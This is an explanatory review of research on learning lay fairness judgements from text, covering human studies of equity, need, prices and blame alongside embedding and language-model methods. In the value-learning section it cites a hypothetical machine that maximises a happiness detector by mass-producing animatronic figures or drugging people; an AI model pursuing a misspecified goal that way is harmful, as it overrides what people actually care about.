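# Learning lay fairness judgements from text: how far machine learning approximates what people find fair

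## What it means to learn fairness judgements from text

A lay fairness judgement is an ordinary person's verdict that an act towards someone was fair or unfair. Nearly everyone would call the act described in "The jury convicted the innocent" unfair, but people disagree about other acts. When a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, most people object, while a minority sees nothing wrong. Psychologists and economists have studied such judgements for decades. More recently, computer scientists have tried to reproduce them with models that learn from large collections of text.

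To judge the jury's act as people do, a machine would need to know that a conviction harms the person convicted, that people accept this harm when the person is guilty, and that the word "innocent" therefore makes the act worse. Counting pleasant and unpleasant words gives the wrong answer. In *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings*, Izzidien, Fitz and colleagues (2022) ran the sentence through VADER, a program that uses a word list to score the mood of a text from -1 to +1. The sentence scored +0.34, mildly positive, because the list rates "innocent" as positive and none of the other words as negative. To judge the shovel price rise, the machine would need to know that a storm makes people need shovels, that the store paid no more for its stock than before, and that customers resent a seller who profits from their need. It would also have to represent disagreement,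 since 82 percent of the 107 people whom Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler surveyed for *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986) called the price rise unfair and the rest did not.

### Verdicts, factors and what is in fact fair

A machine that "gets fairness right" could be doing any of three things. It could predict people's verdict on an act, given as a label or rating. It could track the factors, such as need, desert or responsibility, that change people's judgements when an experimenter varies them. Or it could identify what is in fact fair, which is an ethical question that surveys can't settle. All three differ from statistical fairness in machine learning, which concerns whether a classifier treats groups alike, for instance by approving loans to men and women at equal rates.

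Most people judge the price rise in the shovel case unfair, and their judgement depends partly on the reason for the rise. Kahneman and colleagues also described a grocer who, during a local lettuce shortage, pays 30 cents more per head at wholesale and charges customers 30 cents more. Here 79 percent found the rise acceptable. Customers pay more in both cases, but only the hardware store gains from the increase. Someone may believe the higher shovel price is fair, perhaps because it leaves some shovels for those who need them most, and still predict correctly that most of the neighbours will disagree. Kahneman and colleagues took no position on what is in fact fair. In their paper, "it is fair" is shorthand for "a substantial majority of the population thinks it is fair".

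A system can predict people's verdicts about fairness without tracking the factors behind them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare this with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and would not thereby be competent at mathematics. The comparison fits lay fairness only in part, because mathematical answers are right or wrong regardless of what people say, whereas people's answers are the standard for someone who wants to know what people find fair. But the worry about new cases still applies. A system that gets the usual verdicts right without tracking the features that produced them may well go wrong when those features appear in an unfamiliar combination. Most existing tests would not catch this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed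 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and conclude that such evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgements on carefully curated scenarios.

Once people use a system, it is also hard to keep its verdicts from acting as norms. Delphi's developers trained it on a large bank of people's moral judgements and presented it as purely descriptive. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that a model which generates moral judgements cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms, because a moral judgement prescribes how things ought to be. This objection is persuasive against a program that prints "this is unfair", but much less so against one that prints "about four in five people would call this unfair", which is a forecast that a survey could check.

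### Why learn values, and why from text

An alternative to learning is to write the rules by hand. A programmer might write that raising the price of a good in short supply is unfair. This rule fits the shovel case, but it also classifies the grocer's conduct as unfair, and four out of five people disagree. The programmer can add an exception for higher costs, but must then specify which costs count, who may pass them on, and how to treat wages and rents. Fairness questions about juries would still need separate rules.

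Soares (2015) argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that nobody can specify human values by hand. He cites an early proposal to train a simple recogniser of positive emotion on faces, voices and body language, and then build a machine to produce as much of that emotion as possible. The machine would score highest by making vast numbers of animatronic figures that imitate happiness. If it were forbidden to make them, it would turn to the next-best option, such as drugging people. The goal is at fault because it omits dimensions that people care about, so a machine pursuing it may push those dimensions outside normal bounds.

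Value learning means getting a machine to infer what people value from evidence. Soares compares it to recognising cats in videos, where nobody can write an exact criterion for a cat but engineers can train a recogniser on labelled examples. The value-learning problem is how to do this reliably for values. A further problem is how to build a system that acts on what it has learned. Soares illustrates a danger of labelled examples with an old machine-learning parable. A classifier trained to spot tanks hidden among trees did very well on pictures held back for testing, then failed on new ones. The pictures with tanks had been taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny one, and the classifier had learned to detect brightness. A fairness learner could go wrong in the same way. If most of the unfair acts in its examples involve violent verbs, it may learn to detect those verbs, and would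 then have little basis for judging a case about shovels that contains none.

Developers still use rules because they have some advantages. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes two broad approaches to guiding a model: giving it clear rules and decision procedures, or cultivating good judgement. In presenting the document, Anthropic acknowledged that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, and it kept a few for especially high-stakes behaviour. Elsewhere it relies mainly on judgement, because rules can fit badly in situations that nobody anticipated.

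Text is an attractive source for learning fairness judgements because it can record why people approve or disapprove of an action. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that machines could learn people's values by observing what they do and inferring what goal would explain it. He then pointed to books, films and the web, which record human actions together with attitudes to them: "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". A camera in the hardware store would record the new price tag, while a newspaper story would also record that customers were angry and what they were angry about.

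Written evidence is still skewed, because people write about what they find worth remarking on. Izzidien and colleagues tested this kind of evidence by scoring 36 sentences on how much closer they were to "it was fair" than to "it was unfair". The lowest score went to "the man excused the visitor", which their list classed as fair. They suggest that people seldom need to excuse anything except unfair acts, so the word tends to appear in text about unfairness. Written evidence also includes published research, and Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) warn in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that a model may simply repeat results it has memorised. In that case, a correct answer about snow shovels would show only that the 1986 survey was in its training data.

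### Embeddings, language models and probes

An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word or a sentence. Training places texts that people use in similar ways close together, so that "helped" ends up nearer to "assisted" than to "invoiced". To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths as vectors, leaving a score from -1 to +1 for how closely they point in the same direction. For lists of two numbers, (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25 or 0.96, (3, 4) and (-4, 3) score 0, and (3, 4) and (-3, -4) score -1. Real embeddings contain more numbers. The Universal Sentence Encoder, one of the two embedding models that Izzidien and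 colleagues used, produces 512 per sentence.

Subtracting the embedding of "it was harmful" from that of "it was beneficial" gives a direction that points roughly from harm towards benefit, and a sentence can be scored against it. A fairness vector is a direction that combines several such pairs of opposed phrases. Izzidien and colleagues used theirs to score "the jury convicted the innocent" at -0.168, on the unfair side. The word list had failed on this sentence. Phrases used in similar ways can still differ in meaning, however. In the same encoder, "responsible" has a similarity of 0.71 with "not responsible" and 0.55 with "irresponsible", although the two negatives mean much the same.

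A language model learns from text to assign a probability to each possible next word, and it writes by repeating this step. Developers often train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, which lets researchers ask it survey questions directly. Horton and colleagues did this with the question about the price of shovels. They told OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer as a person with one of six political outlooks, gave it one of four new prices, and collected 100 answers for each combination, 2,400 in all. They could then compare the share of "unfair" answers with the share in a human survey. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were identical, so repeated answers from one model are a poor substitute for answers from 100 people.

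Besides asking a language model for its judgements, researchers can study what it has learned by examining its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a sentence. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to test whether a concept can be read from those activations. For example, they might record the activations for several hundred sentences labelled "fair" or "unfair", fit the probe on most of them, and check it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in some form, but the model may not use it when giving a verdict, and the probe may have found a word that tends to accompany fairness rather than fairness itself. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), a study of the internals of 14 models, shows that both doubts are serious. The moral features it located mostly detected a moral word at the end of the prompt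 and responded much less to content. The models did hold information about the moral standard even when they weren't asked for it, but removing the corresponding direction in the activations lowered the moral verdict only a little.

### Measuring agreement

When verdicts are labels, researchers count how many of a model's labels match people's. For the label "fair", precision is the share of the acts a model labels fair that people also call fair, and recall is the share of the acts people call fair that the model also labels fair. If people call four acts out of ten fair, and a model labels five fair, three of them correctly, its precision is 3/5, or 0.60, and its recall is 3/4, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here, and falls steeply if either one is low.

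Izzidien and colleagues tested their fairness vector on 100 fair and 100 unfair sentences. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, it labelled 73 of the fair sentences and 10 of the unfair ones as fair, for a precision of 88 percent (73/83), a recall of 73 percent and an F1 of 79.8. Labelling every sentence fair would give an F1 of 66.7. The choice of sentences matters at least as much as the score. Three volunteers labelled all 200, and their labels matched the compilers' every time, so the list consists of uncontested cases like the jury and leaves out contested ones like the shovels. A single label would also hide the respondents who found the shovel price rise acceptable.

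When verdicts are ratings on a scale, the usual measure is correlation, which runs from -1 to +1 and measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight-line relationship. It ignores how large the ratings are. If people rate three acts -2, 0 and +2 and a model rates them -4, 0 and +4, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model gets two of the three ratings wrong by two points.

This happens with real models. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and those of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. The result encouraged the idea that models could stand in for human subjects. Matthew Grizzard's team later compared two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror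 Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlation was again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good acts better than people did and bad acts worse, much as in the three-act example. They also used fewer distinct scores. One model gave nine different scores across all the situations and the other gave 16, while the human averages had 57 different values.

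The same stretching can occur when models choose between options. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested a range of models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. GPT-4 models' preferences mostly ran in the same direction as people's but were stronger. For example, their preference for saving humans over animals exceeded 0.9, compared with 0.6 for people on the same scale. These studies concern moral judgement in general, including fairness, but the arithmetic is the same for fairness ratings, so a correlation should be reported with the typical size of the errors.

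F1 and correlation are computed on a single wording of each test item. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adds verdict stability, a check that needs no human ratings. A model's verdict on a scenario should stay the same when the punctuation or phrasing changes but every morally relevant feature is kept. A model that agrees with people on a fixed set of items can still fail this check.

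### Three views and four questions

Some researchers conclude from results like these that word statistics already encode the factors people weigh, so that embeddings and simple arithmetic recover a good part of lay fairness judgements. Others point to large language models, which they say predict people's judgements well. Critics of both argue that predicting verdicts is not the same as learning a value. The disagreement is about four questions: whether models respond to the events a text describes or to its wording, whether they weigh the factors as people do, whose judgements they learn, and whether an accurate model of fairness judgements would make a system act fairly.

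## What people weigh when they judge an act fair or unfair

Answering any of these questions requires a human standard to compare the models with. Psychologists and economists have spent some sixty years building one, mostly by changing a single detail of a situation and checking whether people's judgements change. They began with pay, and much of what they know concerns who gets how much. But people who describe injustices from their own lives often complain of other things, such as a false accusation or a broken promise, so a model fitted only to the pay studies would learn only part of what people consider fair or unfair.

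### Reward in proportion to contribution

The most influential early account came out of General Electric, where Adams (1963), in *Toward an Understanding of Inequity*, treated a job as an exchange. A worker brings inputs, such as effort, training and seniority, and receives outcomes, such as pay, status and interesting work. The worker then compares the balance between them with somebody else's, usually a colleague's. In a 1965 chapter Adams wrote equity as two equal ratios:

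own outcomes / own inputs = other's outcomes / other's inputs

Suppose one person earns $800 for 40 hours and a colleague earns $400 for 20. Both earn $20 an hour, so neither has grounds for complaint. If the colleague's pay rises to $600, the first person's pay starts to look unfair, although it has not changed.

An input counts only if the person who has it thinks it is relevant. Adams describes Paris-born clerks at a bank in Paris who did the same work for the same pay as colleagues born in the provinces. The Paris-born clerks felt underpaid because they thought a Parisian upbringing deserved higher pay, but the bank's managers disagreed. A reader could not detect this grievance from a description of everyone's duties and salaries.

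The ratios also imply that overpaid people should feel uneasy, which is harder to believe. To test this, Adams and Rosenbaum hired 22 male students to interview the public at $3.50 an hour. They told half of the students that they lacked the training and experience for that rate, and the other half that they were fully qualified. The students who felt overpaid completed 42 percent more interviews per minute. Fear of losing the job might explain this, so Arrowood had some of his interviewers post their work to New York, believing he would never see it. Those who felt overpaid still did more. When the pay was 30 cents per interview instead, overpaid students did fewer interviews than the others. In a later experiment, they also did each interview more thoroughly, writing down about 70 words of answers, compared with 45 for the others.

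The groups were small, and the number of interviews someone conducts is only indirect evidence of what they find fair. People also seem to mind underpayment sooner than overpayment. Adams cites Elliott Jaques's observations of British workers, who complained or thought of changing jobs when their pay was 10 percent below the level they considered equitable. At 10 to 15 percent above that level, they showed bravado with some underlying unease. A model that assumed equally strong reactions to underpayment and overpayment would misjudge how strongly people react.

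People weigh status as well as money when they judge fairness. In a study of eight supermarkets, Clark looked at checkout teams in which a "bundler" packed the goods and ranked below the "ringer" at the till. Sometimes a college student of 21 had to bundle for a schoolgirl of 17. Both bundlers and ringers called such pairings unfair, and one bundler admitted to slowing down on purpose. Of the two stores Clark studied most closely, the one with more mismatched pairs needed 3.85 hours of labour per $100 of sales, while the other needed 3.04. Stores differ in many ways, so mismatched pairs may not explain the whole gap.

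### Equality and need

By the early 1970s equity theory dominated research on justice. Dissatisfied with that research, the social psychologist Morton Deutsch proposed in *Equity, Equality, and Need* (1975) that people choose a principle of fairness to suit the relationship. When a group's main goal is to produce something, they reward contribution. When the goal is to get along, they share equally, and when it is to look after one another's welfare, they share according to need. On this account, giving the most to the best performer could be fair in a sales team but unfair at a family dinner.

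Experiments support at least the part about need. In *Needs-Based Justice*, the political philosopher David Miller reviews several in which people were more inclined to divide goods by need when the recipients were friends. He also describes an experiment by Yaari and Bar-Hillel that separates needs from tastes. They asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two men, Jones and Smith. Jones gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. Most respondents gave Jones eight grapefruit and Smith the rest, so each got 800 milligrams.

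In another version, the same numbers represented how much the men enjoyed the fruit, measured by what they would pay for it. The most popular answer gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which raised the total from 1,600 to 1,800 but left Jones with twice as much as Smith. Since the arithmetic was identical in both versions, the respondents must have weighed needs differently from likings.

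People weigh need against other considerations. Scott and Bornstein asked people to allocate medicine, which only helps people who are ill, and varied how much each recipient had contributed to a shared task. Their respondents still wanted to give some weight to contribution, even if that left somebody's need unmet. Need counted for more when a flood had made it urgent. It counts for less when people have brought it on themselves, for instance by wasting money or damaging their health, though mainly when resources are scarce. When resources are ample, only conservative respondents tend to withhold help for this reason.

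"To each according to their needs" also leaves open how to weigh needs. Miller notes that people consider how large a need is, how it compares with other people's, and how much good the available resources would do. Philosophers have tried to combine these in one formula. A simple version gives extra weight to the neediest by counting a reduction in need from 100 to 99 as 100 points and a reduction from 10 to 9 as 10. But because the points add up, curing enough headaches would outweigh a kidney transplant. When people choose how to allocate health care, many prefer to leave patients equally badly off. Applied strictly, that rule could forbid treating either of two patients when only one operation is available. Miller concludes that no single formula captures what people believe, which makes a single number for "need" unlikely to serve a model well.

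### Effort and luck

Adams's concept of equity leaves open whether people deserve a reward for luck. Cappelen and three co-authors studied this question in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), using an experiment with Norwegian students. Each student decided how much money to invest, and chance decided whether the investment doubled or quadrupled. The researchers then paired the students and asked each one to propose how to divide the pair's joint earnings.

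If Anna invests 200 kroner and quadruples it, while Bjørn invests 100 and doubles it, they have 800 + 200 = 1,000 kroner to divide. Someone who objects to any inequality gives each of them 500. Someone who thinks people should keep what they produced gives Anna 800. A third person might divide the money in proportion to investment, so that the shares depend on people's choices and not their luck. Anna gets 667 in that case because she invested two-thirds of the money.

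Cappelen and his co-authors estimated that about 44 percent of the students thought the equal split was fair, 38 percent the division by investment, and 18 percent the division by earnings, so no view had a majority even among students at one school. They had to infer these shares with a statistical model because the students were dividing money they could keep, and each proposal reflected both self-interest and an idea of fairness.

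### Prices, wages and what people are used to

Respondents to the survey that asked about the snow shovels had no money at stake. Kahneman and colleagues telephoned randomly chosen residents of Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985. They often wrote two versions of a question that differed in one detail and asked different people each version, so that nobody could adjust one answer to match the other. The table shows the share who called each act unfair.

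| Act | Unfair | The same act with a change | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop cuts its employee's wage from $9 to $7 an hour because others now work for $7 | 83% | The employee leaves and the shop pays a replacement $7 | 27% |
| A company that is making money cuts wages by 5% amid high unemployment | 77% | The company is losing money | 32% |
| A company cuts wages by 7% when there is no inflation | 62% | It raises wages by 5% when inflation is 12% | 22% |
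| A company cuts wages by 10% | 61% | It cancels a customary 10% bonus | 20% |
| A dealer charges $200 above list price for a scarce car | 71% | The dealer ends a $200 discount on it | 42% |
| A store auctions its last popular doll before Christmas | 74% | The proceeds go to UNICEF | 21% |

Kahneman and colleagues explain these answers with two entitlements. Customers, tenants and workers are entitled to the terms they are used to, and a firm is entitled to its usual profit. A firm may therefore pass on a loss to them, but it may not raise its profit at their expense. This explains why a wage cut seems less unfair when the company is losing money, and why a replacement who never earned $9 can be paid $7 without being wronged.

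Most respondents would let a firm pass on all of its extra costs, but only about half thought it had to share its savings. For example, 53 percent found it acceptable for a factory to leave its price unchanged when its cost per table fell by $20.

In the pair of questions about inflation, workers lose about 7 percent of their buying power either way, but respondents see a cut in nominal pay as a loss and a rise as a gain. Economists would call this a mistake, but a model of lay fairness judgements would still have to reproduce it. Respondents were also oddly insensitive to amounts. About three-quarters objected when a grocery chain charged 5 percent more in a town where it had no competitor, and the answers hardly changed when the figure was 10 or 15 percent.

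Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people use the terms they are used to as a baseline for judging fairness because those terms are normal, even though they may not be just. They also suggest that an arrangement that first seemed unfair can become the baseline in time. People may therefore protest against a price one year but no longer protest against the same price a few years later.

### How a decision is made and how people are treated

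People also weigh how a decision was reached, which the studies above did not test. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), Thibaut and Walker compared procedures for settling legal disputes. In some, the two sides presented their own evidence, and in others an investigator collected it for them. Participants found it fairer when the disputants controlled the presentation, and losers as well as winners tended to think so.

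People find a procedure fairer when they have a say, and the chance to influence the decision explains only part of this effect. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in 1990 by setting students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter decided on the target, some could do so only afterwards, when it could make no difference, and some had no say at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke.

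Leventhal drew up a longer list of rules in 1980. A fair procedure is consistent across people and over time, free of bias and based on accurate information. It allows mistakes to be corrected, takes account of everyone affected, and meets ordinary ethical standards. Leventhal arrived at these rules mostly by reasoning, but researchers have since built many questionnaires on them. A 2001 meta-analysis by Colquitt and colleagues statistically pooled the results of 183 studies of justice in organisations. It distinguished fair outcomes, fair procedures, respectful treatment and honest explanation. People who rate an employer well on one of these usually rate it well on the others, but each helps to explain their overall sense of fairness beyond what the others explain.

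For *What People Regard as Unjust* (1990), Mikula, Petri and Tanzer asked people to describe unjust events from their own lives, whereas the researchers above all chose what to ask about. Many of the events involved how somebody had treated them, such as by blaming them without cause, failing to recognise their work or breaking a promise, and had little to do with shares or formal procedures. In a 1985 American study, Messick and colleagues had people list fair and unfair things that they and others do. The lists were full of ordinary conduct, and people attributed more of the fair acts to themselves and more of the unfair ones to others.

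The events people recall in such an exercise may not be the most common ones, since a false accusation is easier to remember than a slightly low wage. The studies still show what people call "unfair". A test set made up of bonuses and price rises would contain few of these cases, so a model could do very well on it without being able to tell a deserved reprimand from an undeserved one.

### Unfair or merely unlucky

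People seldom call a loss unfair because of its size alone. Kahneman and colleagues described a landlord who raised the rent to cover his increased costs, although the tenant lived on a fixed income and would have to move out. Only 25 percent of respondents called this unfair. Another landlord raised the rent by $40 a month more than he had planned because he learned that his tenant had taken a job nearby and was unlikely to leave, and 91 percent called that unfair. The respondents were reacting to the landlord's reason. Losing one's home is far worse than paying another $40 a month, so a model that scored acts by the harm they do would rank these two the wrong way round.

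In *A Theory of Blame* (2014), Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe describe the order in which people look for information when they assign blame. After noticing that something bad has happened, people ask whether somebody caused it and, if so, whether that person did it intentionally. If the act was intentional, they want to know the reasons, and a good enough reason can remove the blame. If it was unintentional, they ask whether the person should have prevented it and whether they could have.

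People can judge the same loss differently depending on its cause and the reasons behind it. Suppose a worker loses a week's pay. If a storm shut the factory and everyone accepts that no work means no wages, the worker has been unlucky. If a payroll clerk typed the wrong number, the worker will blame the clerk for carelessness, and also the firm if it refuses to correct the mistake. If a manager withheld the pay to punish the worker for complaining, nearly everybody would call it unfair. If the manager withheld it openly because the firm would otherwise close, opinions would probably divide, much as they did over wage cuts at a company that was losing money.

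Outcomes still matter to some kinds of judgement. In a 2008 paper, *Crime and Punishment*, Cushman separately varied what a person wanted, what she believed would happen and what did happen. In one story, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class, and her partner's hand is burned in some versions but not in others. People judged whether Jenny had acted wrongly mainly by what she wanted and believed, but when they judged how much blame or punishment she deserved, they also considered whether her partner was hurt. Cushman didn't ask whether Jenny had been unfair, and it isn't obvious which pattern judgements of fairness would follow. But the result is a reason not to pool ratings of "wrong", "blameworthy" and "unfair" as if they were one scale.

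People can also escape blame by leaving the act to someone else. Izzidien and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamman and co-authors in which people who could share money preferred to let an agent decide, and recipients got much less as a result. In another experiment, by Bartling and Fischbacher, a measure of how responsible each person was for the outcome was a better predictor of whom people punished than measures based on a dislike of inequality or on reciprocity.

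### What people give in dictator games

Much of this work on responsibility relies on the dictator game. An experimenter gives one person, the "dictator", some money, and the dictator decides how much of it, if any, to give to an anonymous recipient who has no say. Because the recipient can't retaliate or return the favour, any giving must have some other motive. Dictators give away about 28 percent of the money on average, according to a meta-analysis by Engel (2011).

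Engel's data covered 25 years of research and 20,813 trials. Izzidien and colleagues report that, apart from age, the recipient's need and the legitimacy of the recipient's claim increased giving the most. Ortmann and Zhang later calculated the statistical power of the underlying studies, the chance that a study would detect an effect of the size Engel found. The reported figure was 1 for four of the five studies of deserving recipients and above 0.6 for the fifth, but below 0.2 where the recipient had earned the money. Izzidien and colleagues call these numbers effect sizes, but they appear to be power. If so, the studies of earned claims were too small to establish much on their own.

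Not all dictators respond to need. In *Evidence on Need-sensitive Giving Behavior*, Traub, Schwaninger and colleagues (2021) told dictators the recipients' incomes, what public benefits the recipients received, how far they had travelled to the laboratory and how needy they said they were. They classed 139 of 246 dictators, or 57 percent, as sensitive to need.

People also give more when they feel responsible for the recipient. In one study, the sentence "Note that he relies on you" almost eliminated selfish choices. *Using Word Embeddings Based on Psychological Studies of Fairness* (Izzidien and Stillwell, 2021) cites an experiment by Cryder and Loewenstein with 80 participants. Those who alone decided a recipient's outcome were about three times as likely to give as those who shared the decision. Izzidien and colleagues conclude from such results that responsibility is the main factor in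 fairness judgements.

The conclusion goes further than the evidence, partly because "responsibility" covers several things. A dictator may have a duty towards someone who depends on the gift, which makes giving more likely. A manager may be to blame for a loss, which makes a verdict harsher. A patient may have brought an illness on himself, which weakens his claim to help. A model that tracked how responsible someone was, but not who was responsible or for what, would confuse these cases.

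What people give in a dictator game may differ from what they would judge fair if somebody else were giving. A dictator who keeps everything may agree that this is unfair and want the money anyway, while one who gives generously may be acting out of kindness and see nothing unfair in a smaller gift. Miller describes a small experiment by Lamm and Schwinger that separates kindness from fairness. Participants divided money between two recipients, one of them needier, and half were told to do it justly. This instruction increased the weight they gave to need between casual acquaintances but reduced it between close friends, as though people who would otherwise have been generous had started to think about what each friend was owed.

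Dictators also respond to the options they have, and give less when they may take money from the recipient. Engel found no significant effect of this option. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of reproduced studies, reports that Zhang and Ortmann did find one when they reanalysed his data, though they confirmed most of his other results. Giving nothing may look mean when the dictator could only have given money, but fairly decent when the dictator could also have taken it, even though the recipient ends up with the same amount.

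Other games come closer to showing how people judge an act. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse an offer, which leaves both players with nothing. Kahneman and colleagues found that most participants would give up $2 rather than accept an unfair share of $10. In another experiment, they let students split $10 evenly with a stranger who had treated someone else fairly, or $12 evenly with one who had not. About three-quarters chose the fair stranger, though it cost them a dollar. They hadn't been wronged themselves, so they were judging how the strangers had treated someone else.

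### Dividing a bonus among three workers

These considerations can support different decisions in the same case. Ana, Ben and Chloe pack orders in a warehouse, and their manager has a $2,100 bonus to divide among them. On a typical day, Ana packed 80 orders, Ben 40 and Chloe 20. Ana had the only scanner that doubles a packer's speed, which she got by drawing lots. Ben owes $900 in rent, and Chloe owes $1,800 for medical treatment.

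| Principle | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity, by orders packed | $1,200 | $600 | $300 |
| Equity, with the scanner's effect removed | $840 | $840 | $420 |
| Equality | $700 | $700 | $700 |
| Need, with equal shortfalls | $0 | $600 | $1,500 |

The second row counts Ana's 80 orders as 40, the number she would have packed without the scanner. The last row divides the money by need and leaves Ben and Chloe each $300 short of what they owe. The manager could also go by need by dividing the money in proportion to their debts, which gives Ben $700 and Chloe $1,400, or by clearing Chloe's bill completely and giving Ben the remaining $300. All three divisions leave $600 of debt unpaid, so telling the manager to reduce need as far as possible wouldn't help her or him choose. And if Ben had fallen behind with his rent by gambling, many people would put Chloe first, since there isn't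 enough for both.

Suppose the manager pays by orders packed, so that Chloe gets $300. If he announced the rule in January and counted carefully, most people would probably accept the result, even if they preferred another rule. They would be less likely to accept it if he chose the rule in December after seeing who would gain from it, or refused to hear Chloe explain that she had spent weeks training new staff. If the three had always shared the bonus equally, Chloe would see her $300 as a loss of $400. If the figure came from a counting error that the manager corrected when she pointed it out, she would have little reason left to complain. If he had undercounted on purpose to make her leave, the payment would be unfair under any of the four principles.

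Nobody has tested this exact case, so the expected reactions are extrapolations from the studies above. A sentence such as "the manager gave Chloe $300" leaves out nearly all the details people weigh, so a model judging it would have to guess them or request them.

### The factors a faithful model would have to track

The studies support the following list of factors. People weigh these factors differently, so a faithful model would also need to estimate how much people disagree about a given act.

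- What each person contributed and received compared with others, including contributions that only some of them think relevant.
- How much of a contribution came from effort or choice, and how much from luck.
- Who needs what, how urgently, how much help would achieve, and whether they brought the need on themselves.
- The relationship between the people: friends, colleagues, strangers, or buyer and seller.
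- The terms people are used to, and whether a change registers as a loss or as a smaller gain.
- The actor's reason, such as covering a cost or profiting from someone's dependence.
- Whether those affected had a say, and whether the decision was consistent, unbiased, accurate and open to correction.
- Whether the actor showed respect, kept promises, gave honest explanations and accused nobody without cause.
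- Who caused the outcome, whether they intended it, and whether they could and should have prevented it.
- Whether the actor had a duty towards someone who depended on them.

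## The view that word statistics already encode the factors

Ten kinds of factor, each with its own exceptions, would be very hard to write down as rules. Some researchers think this is unnecessary because people reveal how they judge an act through the words they use when writing about it. People writing about a murder are likely to mention prison, grief and blame, while those writing about thanking a friend are more likely to mention gifts and pleasure. In an embedding, "murder" should therefore be near "irresponsible", and "thank" near "joy", even if nobody has labelled either act as right or wrong.

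The linguist J. R. Firth gave the underlying idea its best-known form in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". *Word vector embeddings hold social ontological relations* (Izzidien, 2021) lists several successes of this idea in fields where researchers could check the results. A direction from "poor" to "rich" captures cultural associations that agree with survey data. Embeddings of materials-science papers captured the structure of the periodic table and pointed to useful materials years before anyone discovered them. Embeddings also place "doctor" and "engineer" closer to "man" than to "woman". If embeddings can pick up unintended prejudices from text, they may pick up moral norms in the same way.

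Izzidien also argues that fairness in particular should leave traces in word statistics, because people depend on cooperation and even someone who thinks cruelty is justified does not want to suffer it. People in any culture should therefore write about harmful acts alongside words for pain and punishment, and about helpful acts alongside words for joy and reward. If so, a researcher only has to find the direction in the word vectors that corresponds to these evaluations.

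### Moral choices in embeddings

Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, began with single verbs. They took lists of pleasant and unpleasant words that psychologists use to study people's unspoken attitudes. They then scored about 20,000 verbs in an embedding trained on Google News:

score of a verb = average similarity to the pleasant words − average similarity to the unpleasant words

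The 50 highest-scoring verbs included "enjoy", "hug" and "thank", and the 50 lowest included "poison", "murder" and "slander". One of the lowest was "exculpate", which means to clear somebody of blame. It probably scored low because, like "excused", it often appears near words about wrongdoing.

To get from verbs to choices, Jentzsch and her co-authors used the Universal Sentence Encoder. They compared a question such as "Should I murder people?" with two possible answers:

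bias = cos(question, "Yes, I should") − cos(question, "No, I should not")

A negative bias means the question lies closer to the refusal. Each bias is an average over ten wordings of the question, including "Is it okay to…?" and "Is it polite to…?", though none was about whether the act was fair. The biases separated verbs into dos and don'ts much as the news embedding had, although the two embeddings came from different text.

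A longer paper with the same title, *The Moral Choice Machine*, reports that the rest of the phrase also affects the method's rating. The method rates killing living beings as wrong but not killing time, and helping as right but not helping a thief. The last example comes closest to fairness, because the rating depends on who receives the help.

In *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), members of the same group switched to BERT, an early language model that learned by filling in missing words. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues then replaced the questions and answers with a single direction. They took embeddings of questions about good, neutral and bad actions, such as "Should I help?" and "Should I lie?", and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these embeddings were most spread out. They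 called this the moral direction, and scored any other phrase by how far along it the phrase lay.

Schramowski and colleagues also asked 29 students 117 yes-or-no questions about actions with and without context, such as "kill time" and "kill". Context changed the answers significantly, and BERT's scores correlated strongly with the answers of these students and of a second group recruited online. The direction also helped keep another model, GPT-2, from producing toxic text.

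However, the leading component accounted for only 25.64 percent of the variation among the actions, and for 12.11 percent when the researchers used the Universal Sentence Encoder. They had also picked actions that ranged from good to bad, so goodness was bound to be one of the main ways the actions differed. The correlation with people's answers is therefore better evidence than the existence of the component. Schramowski and colleagues say that language models do not show what is actually right or wrong, and that nobody should use them for moral advice.

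### A fairness vector for verbs

None of these studies singled out fairness. Izzidien tried to do so by choosing words for what people perceive when they ask themselves whether they would accept an act if someone did it to them. The resulting fairness vector was

(responsibility − irresponsibility) + (joy − pain) + (beneficial − harmful) + (liberty − prison)

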